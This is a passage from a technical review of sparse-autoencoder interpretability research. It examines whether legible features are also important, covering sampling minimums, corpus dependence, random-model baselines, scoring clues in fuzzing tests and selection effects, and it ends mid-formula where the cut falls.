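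Simplicity may also affect how large a feature becomes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two unrelated properties of a string of zeros and ones. They call these properties "features", though no SAE is involved. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Each property determined one output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new data. But in the layer just before the outputs, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

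The 2024 experiments identified several causes. Networks usually learn easy properties first, and properties learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A hard property can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Properties present in 10% of training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

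Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the networks used both representations. Moving the activations along the direction for one property could reverse the network's answer about that property without changing its answer about the other. A smaller movement was enough to reverse the answer about the hard property, which accounted for less of the variance. When they kept only the two largest principal components, the network still classified the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance.

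The bias towards simple properties was common but not universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout combined with certain training methods could slightly favour the hard property. The experiments were also designed to give simple and hard properties equal roles, and simple properties may matter more in ordinary networks. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues in which simpler features tended to be more important to an ImageNet classifier's decisions.

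In these experiments, simple properties had large representations, whereas in GPT-2 the largest activations belonged to features that were hard to describe. Size can therefore raise or lower the correlation between legibility and importance. It can also affect which features researchers find. Lampinen and colleagues warn that because SAEs minimise squared reconstruction error, they may be biased towards high-variance features and miss others that the model uses. In the 2025 paper, they argue that ablation doesn't solve this problem, because researchers usually ablate only the candidates that such methods have already found.

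## How data coverage and sampling decide which components get labels

A feature can drop out or get a misleading label at any step of the labelling procedure, from the search for text on which it fires to the choice of which features to report. Features that fire often and strongly on the chosen text are the most likely to get a label, so a relation between legibility and importance among these features may not hold for the rest (see claim (c)).

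### Minimum numbers of examples

Delphi, one of two programs used for much of this labelling, is EleutherAI's version of the procedure that Paulo and colleagues developed. *Automating interpretability with agents* calls it the current standard for labelling SAE features. An example configuration for an early version of delphi includes a feature only if it has at least 200 examples.

The other is SAEBench, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, introduced in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). One of the tests writes and scores labels. It searches 2 million tokens and scores 1,000 features, excluding "dead" ones, which never fire. The 1,000 are drawn at random, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes, so nobody picks the ones that look clear.

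*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench chooses text for each feature. The explainer reads 15 windows of 21 tokens, ten around very strong activations and five sampled with probability proportional to activation. The judge reads 14 other windows, two with very strong activations, two sampled in proportion to activation and ten chosen at random. A feature needs about 19 separate firings to fill all the non-random windows. SAEBench calls the windows sampled in proportion to activation "importance-weighted", but the weight is the size of the activation, not the effect of ablating the feature.

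*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) set other minimums for their experiments. The table shows how often a feature must fire to supply the required examples on average.

| Procedure | Tokens searched | Examples needed | Implied firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi's example setting, with the text used by Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 200 | 1 token in 50,000 |
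| SAEBench, to fill every place | 2 million | 19 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Tian and colleagues | 2 million | 15 | 1 in 133,000 |
| van der Ben and colleagues, minimum | 320,000 | 1 | 1 in 320,000 |
| van der Ben and colleagues, full set | 320,000 | 10 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Zhang and Wang | 25,600 | 80 sequences | about 1 in 300 |

The strictest and loosest rows differ by a factor of about 1,000, so two studies of "the features of an SAE" can describe largely different features. The frequencies are also only a rough guide because firings tend to cluster. A feature for one chemical compound might fire 30 times in a single article and nowhere else, which would satisfy most of these rules but give the explainer little variety.

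Sampling misses a greater share of features in larger SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that, on the same text, about 10% of features in a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B fired fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in the 131,000-feature SAE. They suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. Using longer passages reduced the share of the larger SAE's features that never fired, from 15% when the model processed 256 tokens at a time to 5% when it processed 1,024, the length used to train the SAE.

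Tian and colleagues' second filter cut each example down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side, then kept a feature only if at least 90% of these snippets still activated it. Together the two filters removed an average of 35% of features from SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 features. In Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, they removed 51% of features from the SAE with 65,000 features and 79% from the one with 1 million. The researchers warn that this filtering may favour simpler features. For instance, a feature that tracks position in a paragraph could fire on a large share of tokens and still fail the second filter.

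### How the choice of corpus changes the list

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much scores depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Both SAEs were trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.

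A feature counted as active only if its largest activation exceeded 0.1 in Pythia or 100 in Apertus, where activations are much larger. The next table shows how many features had enough examples in each corpus, in all four, and in total.

| Model and minimum | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 example | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 | 258 |
| Pythia, 10 examples | 143 | 134 | 131 | 133 | 121 | 143 |
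| Apertus, 1 example | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 | 264 |
| Apertus, 10 examples | 130 | 130 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 130 |

When a feature needed only one example to be scored, more than a quarter of the features could be scored on some corpora but not on others. Requiring ten examples made the lists of scorable features much more alike across corpora, but it removed 45% of the Pythia features and 51% of the Apertus features. A strict minimum can therefore make coverage look stable by leaving only the features that fire on every corpus.

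Van der Ben and colleagues call the effect of corpus on coverage "a small selection bias". That is fair for the differences between columns, but many more features were lost earlier, when they had to sample 2,000 features in Apertus to find about 250 active ones. They attribute this to the SAE's sparsity, since 160 of its 65,536 features fire on an average token. But at that rate, an average feature would fire about 780 times in 320,000 tokens. Most features must fire far less often than average, or too weakly to pass the threshold of 100. Either way, the scored features are unusually active, and how often and how strongly a feature fires also affects its measured importance.

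### Labels written from the strongest examples

Features that pass these filters can still get labels that describe only a small part of their activity. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written only from a feature's top-activating examples were often concise and specific but missed its weaker activations. Explanations written from a random sample of a broader set of examples covered more of the feature's activity but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the activation range could produce labels too broad to be informative.

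The top examples also depend on the text searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this before SAEs came into use on language models. BERT, a language model from Google, can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, which the researchers treated as neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and read the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

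In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a battle or a stadium announcement. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who searched only one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

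Neuron 221 was not unusual, as annotators who examined 25 random neurons found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore not evidence that the neuron had a special role in the model.

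Bolukbasi and colleagues propose several causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region for each dataset. Sentences that lie close together also tend to be similar, so the ten most extreme ones may share a topic that has nothing to do with the direction. Annotators contributed too, because the rate at which they reported patterns ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per set of sentences.

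Some meanings did carry over across datasets. The researchers checked whether the frequency of each of 915 words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four at once, which is still far more than chance would produce. The study examined summaries of whole sentences and ablated nothing, so it shows how a label can mislead but not which neurons matter.

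Varied text reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are safer to interpret because their top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile, but concedes that a neuron could still reach its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

Two labels can also score equally because the corpus doesn't contain the cases that would distinguish them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". Suppose every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor. For a neuron that controls the masculine article, the labels "doctor" and "male" then get the same score on any test drawn from that data. Ablation on the same data can't distinguish them either, because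 removing the neuron changes the article in the same sentences whichever label is right. The difference matters because only the "doctor" label suggests that the model infers gender from profession. Deciding between the labels would require sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which a feature associated with refusing requests in chat text did not generalise to ordinary web text.

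### Scores on different texts

For the features active in all four corpora, van der Ben and colleagues wrote and scored a new explanation on each corpus. They then calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within features))

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the corpus changes, and an ICC of 0 means that the scores on one corpus give no information about which features will score well on another. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. They also varied the random draw of examples and the wording of the explanation. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used purity, which measures whether the passages that activate a feature most are the ones that express its labelled concept. Each cell gives the ICC for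 Pythia, then for Apertus.

| Score | Different corpus | Different draw | Paraphrased explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.028 / 0.155 | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.860 / 0.930 |
| Detection | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.824 / 0.926 |
| Fuzzing | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.349 / 0.162 | 0.240 / 0.267 |
| Purity | 0.122 / 0.110 | −0.010 / −0.078 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Simulation scores were stable when only the wording changed but had almost no reliability across corpora. The averages hid this because individual features moved up and down the ranking while Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora.

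Scores can have low reliability across corpora without being noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and the Pile may be specific to a domain. They argue that this can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, because both contain general web text. The argument is good but not conclusive, since the Pile also contains many other kinds of text. A feature could peak on scientific papers in the Pile and on recipes in C4.

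Results from different draws are better evidence of noise, because the corpus stayed the same. For each draw, the researchers took ten of a feature's 100 strongest sequences. In one case, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The explanations were too similar to have caused that spread, so the text used for scoring probably did.

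Scores may also have shifted together from one draw to the next. Pythia's mean simulation score was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. Each mean covers about 240 features, so independent errors should have mostly cancelled out. Test passages shared by many features could cause such a shift, which would lower the ICC even if the features kept the same ranking. The near-zero ICCs for simulation across draws may therefore make the ranking within a single draw look more random than it is.

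Small tests also add noise. The detection score used ten passages where the feature fired and ten where it didn't, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. On the Pile, the score's standard deviation across Pythia's features was 0.086, so two changed answers could move a feature from average to more than one standard deviation above it.

Researchers often want the best-scoring features, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared top-ten lists. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then compared the result with the value expected for random lists. For the Pile and C4, they report an overlap of 0.68 times chance in both models. The lists were therefore no more alike than random ones, but the expected overlap is too small to conclude that they were less alike. Two random lists of ten from 190 features share about half a feature on average. One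 shared feature would give a ratio of almost 2 and none would give 0, so 0.68 must be an average over several comparisons.

Unreliable scores make a relation with importance hard to detect. Random error in a measurement multiplies its correlation with another by the square root of its reliability. Even if importance were measured perfectly and legibility tracked it exactly, a simulation score would correlate with importance at only about 0.17 if its reliability were 0.028, and about 0.39 if it were 0.155. A weak correlation across individual features is therefore little evidence against claim (a), that scores rise with importance. Comparisons of group averages, such as Delisle and Tan's comparison of 100 important features with 100 random ones, are less affected because errors in individual scores partly cancel. Measuring scores and importance on the same text also helps, because a feature's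 ties to one domain then affect both.

The type of SAE mattered much less than these choices. For most scores, it accounted for at most 3% of the variance that van der Ben and colleagues attributed to the five factors they studied. The exception was detection in Apertus, at 15%. They scored at most a few hundred features in one layer of each model, and they call the breakdown approximate.

### Legible features that miss similar text

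A feature can score well and still fail to activate on much of the text its label describes. For example, the label "harmful requests" may fit every example that activates a feature, but the feature may not activate on every harmful request. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of similar texts that activate it.

They measured sensitivity without using a label. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating examples and wrote ten new texts like them. Sensitivity was the fraction of the new texts that activated the feature. Because no label was used, a vague description couldn't make a reliable feature look unreliable. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

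The main test used a 1-million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 random features, 2,061 passed the filters, and 1,347 of those scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's labelling test. Among these highly legible features, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity, but both shares are small. The shares among the features they filtered out are unknown.

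To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. So the failures mostly come from the features rather than from poor imitations.

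SAEBench's test can easily miss low sensitivity, where a feature fails to fire on much of the text that fits its label. Suppose a feature fires on half of all mentions of watermelons. The judge sees four windows where it fires and ten random ones, which will rarely mention watermelons. Given the label "watermelons", the judge gets nearly every answer right, because the test rarely includes the mentions that the feature misses. Across the 2,061 features, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the explanation score and −0.06 with firing frequency.

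One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A "mathematics" feature may stop firing on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires there instead. Ablating the "mathematics" feature then leaves the algebra passages untouched, so its measured importance can understate how much the model relies on mathematics as a concept. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, so this gap between what a label names and what an ablation removes probably grows with dictionary size.

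### Rating explanations on all inputs

The direct remedy is to test an explanation on every input rather than a selected few, but this is expensive with human raters. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one explanation of one image-network neuron against a full set of images, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. Earlier studies avoided this cost by asking people only whether a label matched the images that activated the neuron most. That amounts to measuring recall, which stays perfect no matter how broad the label is.

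Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all images. A small uniform sample would usually contain no examples of a rare concept, so they use importance sampling. Here "importance" refers to how much an image contributes to the estimate. They first ask SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess where the concept appears. Then they favour images where the activation and the guess both depart strongly from their averages, and correct for the uneven sampling:

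ρ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ) āᵢ c̄ᵢ

Here n is the number of sampled images, āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the raters' judgement of whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of drawing the image is pᵢ under uniform sampling and qᵢ under the new scheme. An image ten times as likely to be drawn under the new scheme counts a tenth as much, so the result still estimates the correlation over the whole dataset. SAEBench doesn't correct for its weighted sampling of windows, so its score measures accuracy only on the chosen mixture.

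Importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. The other problem was that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, rating 1,000 images once each would produce about 130 false sightings for one real one. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present.

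With a prior of 1%, three "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to about 75%, while two out of three raise it to only 6%. A majority vote would treat both results as certain. Combining the ratings with the prior cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two changes lowered the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

The method removes much of the bias from choosing easy test inputs, but not the bias from choosing easy neurons. The trial with real raters used five neurons, picked because their concepts were clear, such as "lizard". Raters may disagree much more about vague concepts, and SigLIP's guesses may be less useful for finding them.

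### Choosing which results to publish

Even with perfect labels and measurements, the choice of what to publish can create a relation between legibility and importance. Imagine 400 components, half of them legible and half of them important, with no connection between the two. There are then 100 components of each kind:

| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 100 | 100 |
| Unimportant | 100 | 100 |

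Suppose researchers publish a component only if it has a clear label or a large ablation effect, since one with neither gives them little to write about. They publish 300 components and leave out the 100 with neither. Of the 200 important components they publish, half have clear labels. All 100 of the unimportant ones do, because the researchers would otherwise have left them out. Readers would see a correlation of −0.5 between importance and having a clear label, and might conclude that important components are hard to describe. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox.

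The opposite result occurs if researchers set aside components that matter but that nobody can describe, which empties the top-right cell. All the published important components are then legible, compared with half of the unimportant ones, and the correlation is +0.5. If researchers publish only components that are both legible and important, every published example suggests that the two go together, but there are no other components to compare them with.

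Selecting on legibility alone is less harmful. It leaves the 200 components in the left column. Half of these are important, which is the true rate, but readers can't tell whether that rate is unusual without illegible components for comparison. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues' hand-picked showcase features can show that some legible features affect the output, but not that legible features do so more often than illegible ones.

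## Scores reached without learned meaning

Better coverage would bring more features into the comparison, but their scores could still reflect something other than what the model has learned. Researchers have tested this by removing the learned part and seeing how far the scores fall. They have randomised the language model, fixed half of the SAE at random values, and answered the scoring questions without looking at the explanation.

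### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models, a family of transformer networks, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also made three random versions of each model. The first had the model's initial weights from before training. The second had new random weights, with each matrix matching the mean and variance of its trained counterpart. The third was randomized in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent input tokens, and the trained matrix that produces the logits. As a control, the team ran the trained model on noise by giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

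Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 random features from each SAE, then judged the explanations by fuzzing. Its judgments were near chance on the control. In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap in small models fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

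Many features of the random models respond to a single token. One in layer 28 fires on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", and one in layer 12 fires on "small". The explainer sometimes missed obvious patterns. For example, its label for the "lat" feature began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts".

A random network can have such features because a given token always enters it as the same vector. Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show why random layers needn't destroy this structure. Suppose the activations have the form x = Dz + ε. Here z is a long list of mostly zero values that record what is present in the text, the columns of D are the corresponding directions, and ε is a little noise. A random weight matrix W turns this into

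Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same, so an SAE may be able to recover the same pattern of firing after the layer as before it. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random nonlinear networks, an SAE could reconstruct the output with fairly few active features, almost regardless of whether the input had sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

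They also propose a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. From a feature's top examples, they calculate the share qₜ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token t, and then the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σₜ qₜ log qₜ

The entropy is zero if the feature fires on only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't indicate meaning, because the noise control had high entropy and chance-level scores. But in the largest trained model, some features had both high entropy and high scores. One, in layer 20, fires on parts of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie" and scored 0.90. In the random models, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

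SAEs can find different things in trained and random models even when their average scores are similar. Bloom, who has released SAEs for GPT-2, noted that Anthropic's SAE for a model with random weights looked noticeably different from SAEs for trained models and contained many single-token features. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing networks, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure when the network was trained. They suggest that language is a special case because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input.

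Entropy can also fail to show whether a feature depends on context. EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of zero, the same as a feature that fires on every "stop".

Scores for trained models also depend on the test text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that barely half of the variation in scores among an ordinary model's weights carried over to a new sample of test text, compared with 85–90% in models with few nonzero weights.

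### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In the "frozen decoder" version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. The "soft-frozen decoder" version let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting value stayed at or above 0.8. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder weights stayed random, and training changed only the decoder and the firing thresholds.

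To score explanations, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 randomly chosen features per SAE, then judged whether each label fit 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that didn't. Its accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The team also used RAVEL, which tests whether a causal edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, copying feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The next table gives results for BatchTopK, one type of SAE, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a text's language or topic.

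| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The headline editing comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, uses the soft-frozen decoder. With fully fixed directions, the score was 0.55. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the target fact would never change and the other facts would always stay the same. Fixed random directions improved on that level by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did. Across all the settings tested, full training was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing, 21 of 30 on probing and all 30 on variance explained.

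The soft-frozen decoder can also learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a decoder direction could move a long way towards a real feature while still meeting the 0.8 minimum. But when the team raised the minimum to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score only fell to 0.681. Small movements away from random directions seem to be enough for this test.

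The frozen random encoder is the more informative baseline for legibility, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. In both decoder baselines, the encoder was still trained on the language model's activations, so their high explanation scores don't show that a feature can be legible without learning. With that encoder frozen at random values, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7.

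Even those features can reflect real structure, because the language model was trained and its activations place related texts near each other. A random direction with a high threshold can therefore pick out a coherent group of texts, as happened in BERT. Because the direction was chosen at random, a good label for the group gives no reason to think that the model uses that direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether fully trained SAEs recover the right features when those features are known. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. The directions' firing frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%.

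The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the directions that fire most often. With this spread of frequencies, the top 9% of directions produce about 59% of all firings, and the top 43% produce about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still capture most of the firings.

Unequal frequencies don't explain the whole failure. When every direction fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. The experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. It used no text, so it couldn't test what explanation scores the incorrect features would get.

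Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Answering without the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for clues in the test questions themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. In Neuronpedia's version, positive passages activate the feature and have the active tokens marked, while negative passages don't activate it and have arbitrary tokens marked.

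The number of marks is a clue to whether a passage is positive or negative. In a positive passage, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In each negative passage, it marks a number of tokens equal to the average number with any activation in the positive passages, rounded up. For the GPT-2 features that Chen studied, negative passages therefore had 3.6 marks on average and positive passages had 1.9.

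Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has the same number of marks as the negatives, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. In one test, every negative had two marks and every positive had one, so the rule got all 25 passages right.

The rule has one unfair advantage because Chen gives it the number of marks the negatives have. A version that uses only the unlabelled marks in each test scored 0.902 on 500 new features, while the language models scored 0.844. Its result on 27 tests of Gemma features was inconclusive.

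Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule that looks only at the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of mark patterns on positives and negatives. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and then no such rule can beat guessing. It is 1 when no pattern occurs in both groups, and then a perfect rule exists.

Other widely used tests contain similar clues. In passages built with the current version of delphi, every negative example had a mark at one position, compared with 4.3% of positive examples. A rule that checked only that position scored 0.978. In most of Neuronpedia's stored passages, the middle token has the strongest activation. Predicting activity only there gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

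OpenAI's data files for GPT-2 XL neurons list the five most activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have used it. The comparison shows how easy it is to score well on a mixture of top-activating and random text just by telling the two apart.

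A clue in the data also doesn't mean that the language models relied on it. Chen rebuilt the Neuronpedia tests so that positives and negatives had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only −0.001. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on the marks. It accepted positive passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those passages may have been harder.

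To test whether explanations contain real information, Chen cut passages from web text at random positions, which removed the clue about the middle token. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the real explanations, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.194 and 0.019. Shuffling leaves the passages unchanged, so any clue in them would help equally in both conditions. The real explanations therefore helped to predict when features fire.

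Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about the explanation, but that published orderings of features or SAEs have not been shown to be wrong. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the natural passages. A further experiment linked this drop to passage length, not to whether the peak was in the middle. Yet the 49 features ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.732). The difference in fuzzing scores between two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B also barely changed when Chen equalised the marks.

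The evidence that rankings are sound is limited. The ranking comparison used only one judge and one SAE. When Chen planted a position clue for half of the features, the test for distorted rankings missed it in all 200 trials, so it could also have missed a distortion of similar size in the original data.

### Identical explanation scores, different effects

David Chanin's audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, contains the most direct evidence about importance. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Each feature still fired on the same tokens but added another feature's direction. The explanation score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

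An explanation score that uses only activations therefore can't detect even a complete scrambling of features' effects on the model. This doesn't refute claim (a), that scores rise with importance. In an ordinary SAE, training links each feature's firing to its decoder direction, so more legible features could still be more important. The shuffle shows that researchers have to measure the relation between legibility and importance rather than infer it from the score.

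Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted so that about as many features were active at a time. Its explanation score of 0.694 was fairly close to 0.790, but may reflect no legibility at all. Ten of the 14 passages in SAEBench's test are random ones that usually don't activate the feature, so a judge that always said the feature was inactive would be right about 71% of the time.

Small differences between average scores can also arise by chance. When Chanin repeated the explanation test on the same SAE with different random seeds, using 1,000 features each time, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.004. By Chanin's calculation, two SAEs tested once each would need to score at least 0.016 apart for the difference to be reliable. In another SAE, tested with 200 features, the standard deviation was 0.010, which would raise that threshold to about 0.04. Korznikov and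 colleagues also tested 200 features per SAE, though with a different procedure, and found a gap of 0.03 between trained SAEs and the baselines. That gap may be too small to establish with a single run.

Benchmarks that intervene on features are not automatically better. Two in SAEBench remove selected features and measure the effect on simple classifiers trained to recognise concepts. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether the removal damages the classifier for one concept but not those for related concepts. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether the removal stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. In some settings, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, Spurious Correlation Removal gave an SAE whose features exactly matched the true ones a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. RAVEL's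 combined score was much more consistent, varying by about 0.2% between seeds.

The random-network experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that features can be legible in a network that has learned nothing. They point out that a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so changes in its loss have no useful interpretation. The experiment can't show whether legible features in a trained network matter more or less than others. The editing results of Korznikov and colleagues don't answer this question either, because RAVEL learns which combination of features to edit and doesn't measure the effect of each one.

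Chen's distinction between levels and orderings matters here because a correlation depends on differences between features. A clue that raised every feature's score equally would leave the correlation with importance unchanged, but one that helped some features more than others could strengthen or weaken it. In Neuronpedia's tests, the number of marks depends on how many tokens in a passage activate the feature, and features that fire on more tokens also tend to have larger average ablation effects. If a judge relied on the marks, its scores could therefore be related to importance even if the explanations contributed nothing.

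## Labels taken from inputs and effects on outputs

Labels usually describe the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the output. Several teams have tested whether features with clear labels also have large effects, but they rarely compared explanation scores directly with the damage caused by ablating a feature. Some ranked features by how closely their activations track an answer. Many measured effects by steering, which adds a feature's decoder direction to the activations, rather than by ablation.

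### What activation data leave open

In the "Turkish" example, a feature ranked first on activation evidence but had almost no effect on the answer. Guo and colleagues also prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can't, in general, determine the effect of an edit.

Suppose two models have the same two-dimensional layer, with activations a and b, and b is 0 on every available prompt. The first model outputs a, and the second outputs a + 5b. The models give the same output on every available prompt, so any correlation or explanation score computed from those prompts is the same for both. But adding 1 to b raises the second model's output by 5 and doesn't change the first's.

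The proof generalises this example. It replaces the model's output function F with

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀),

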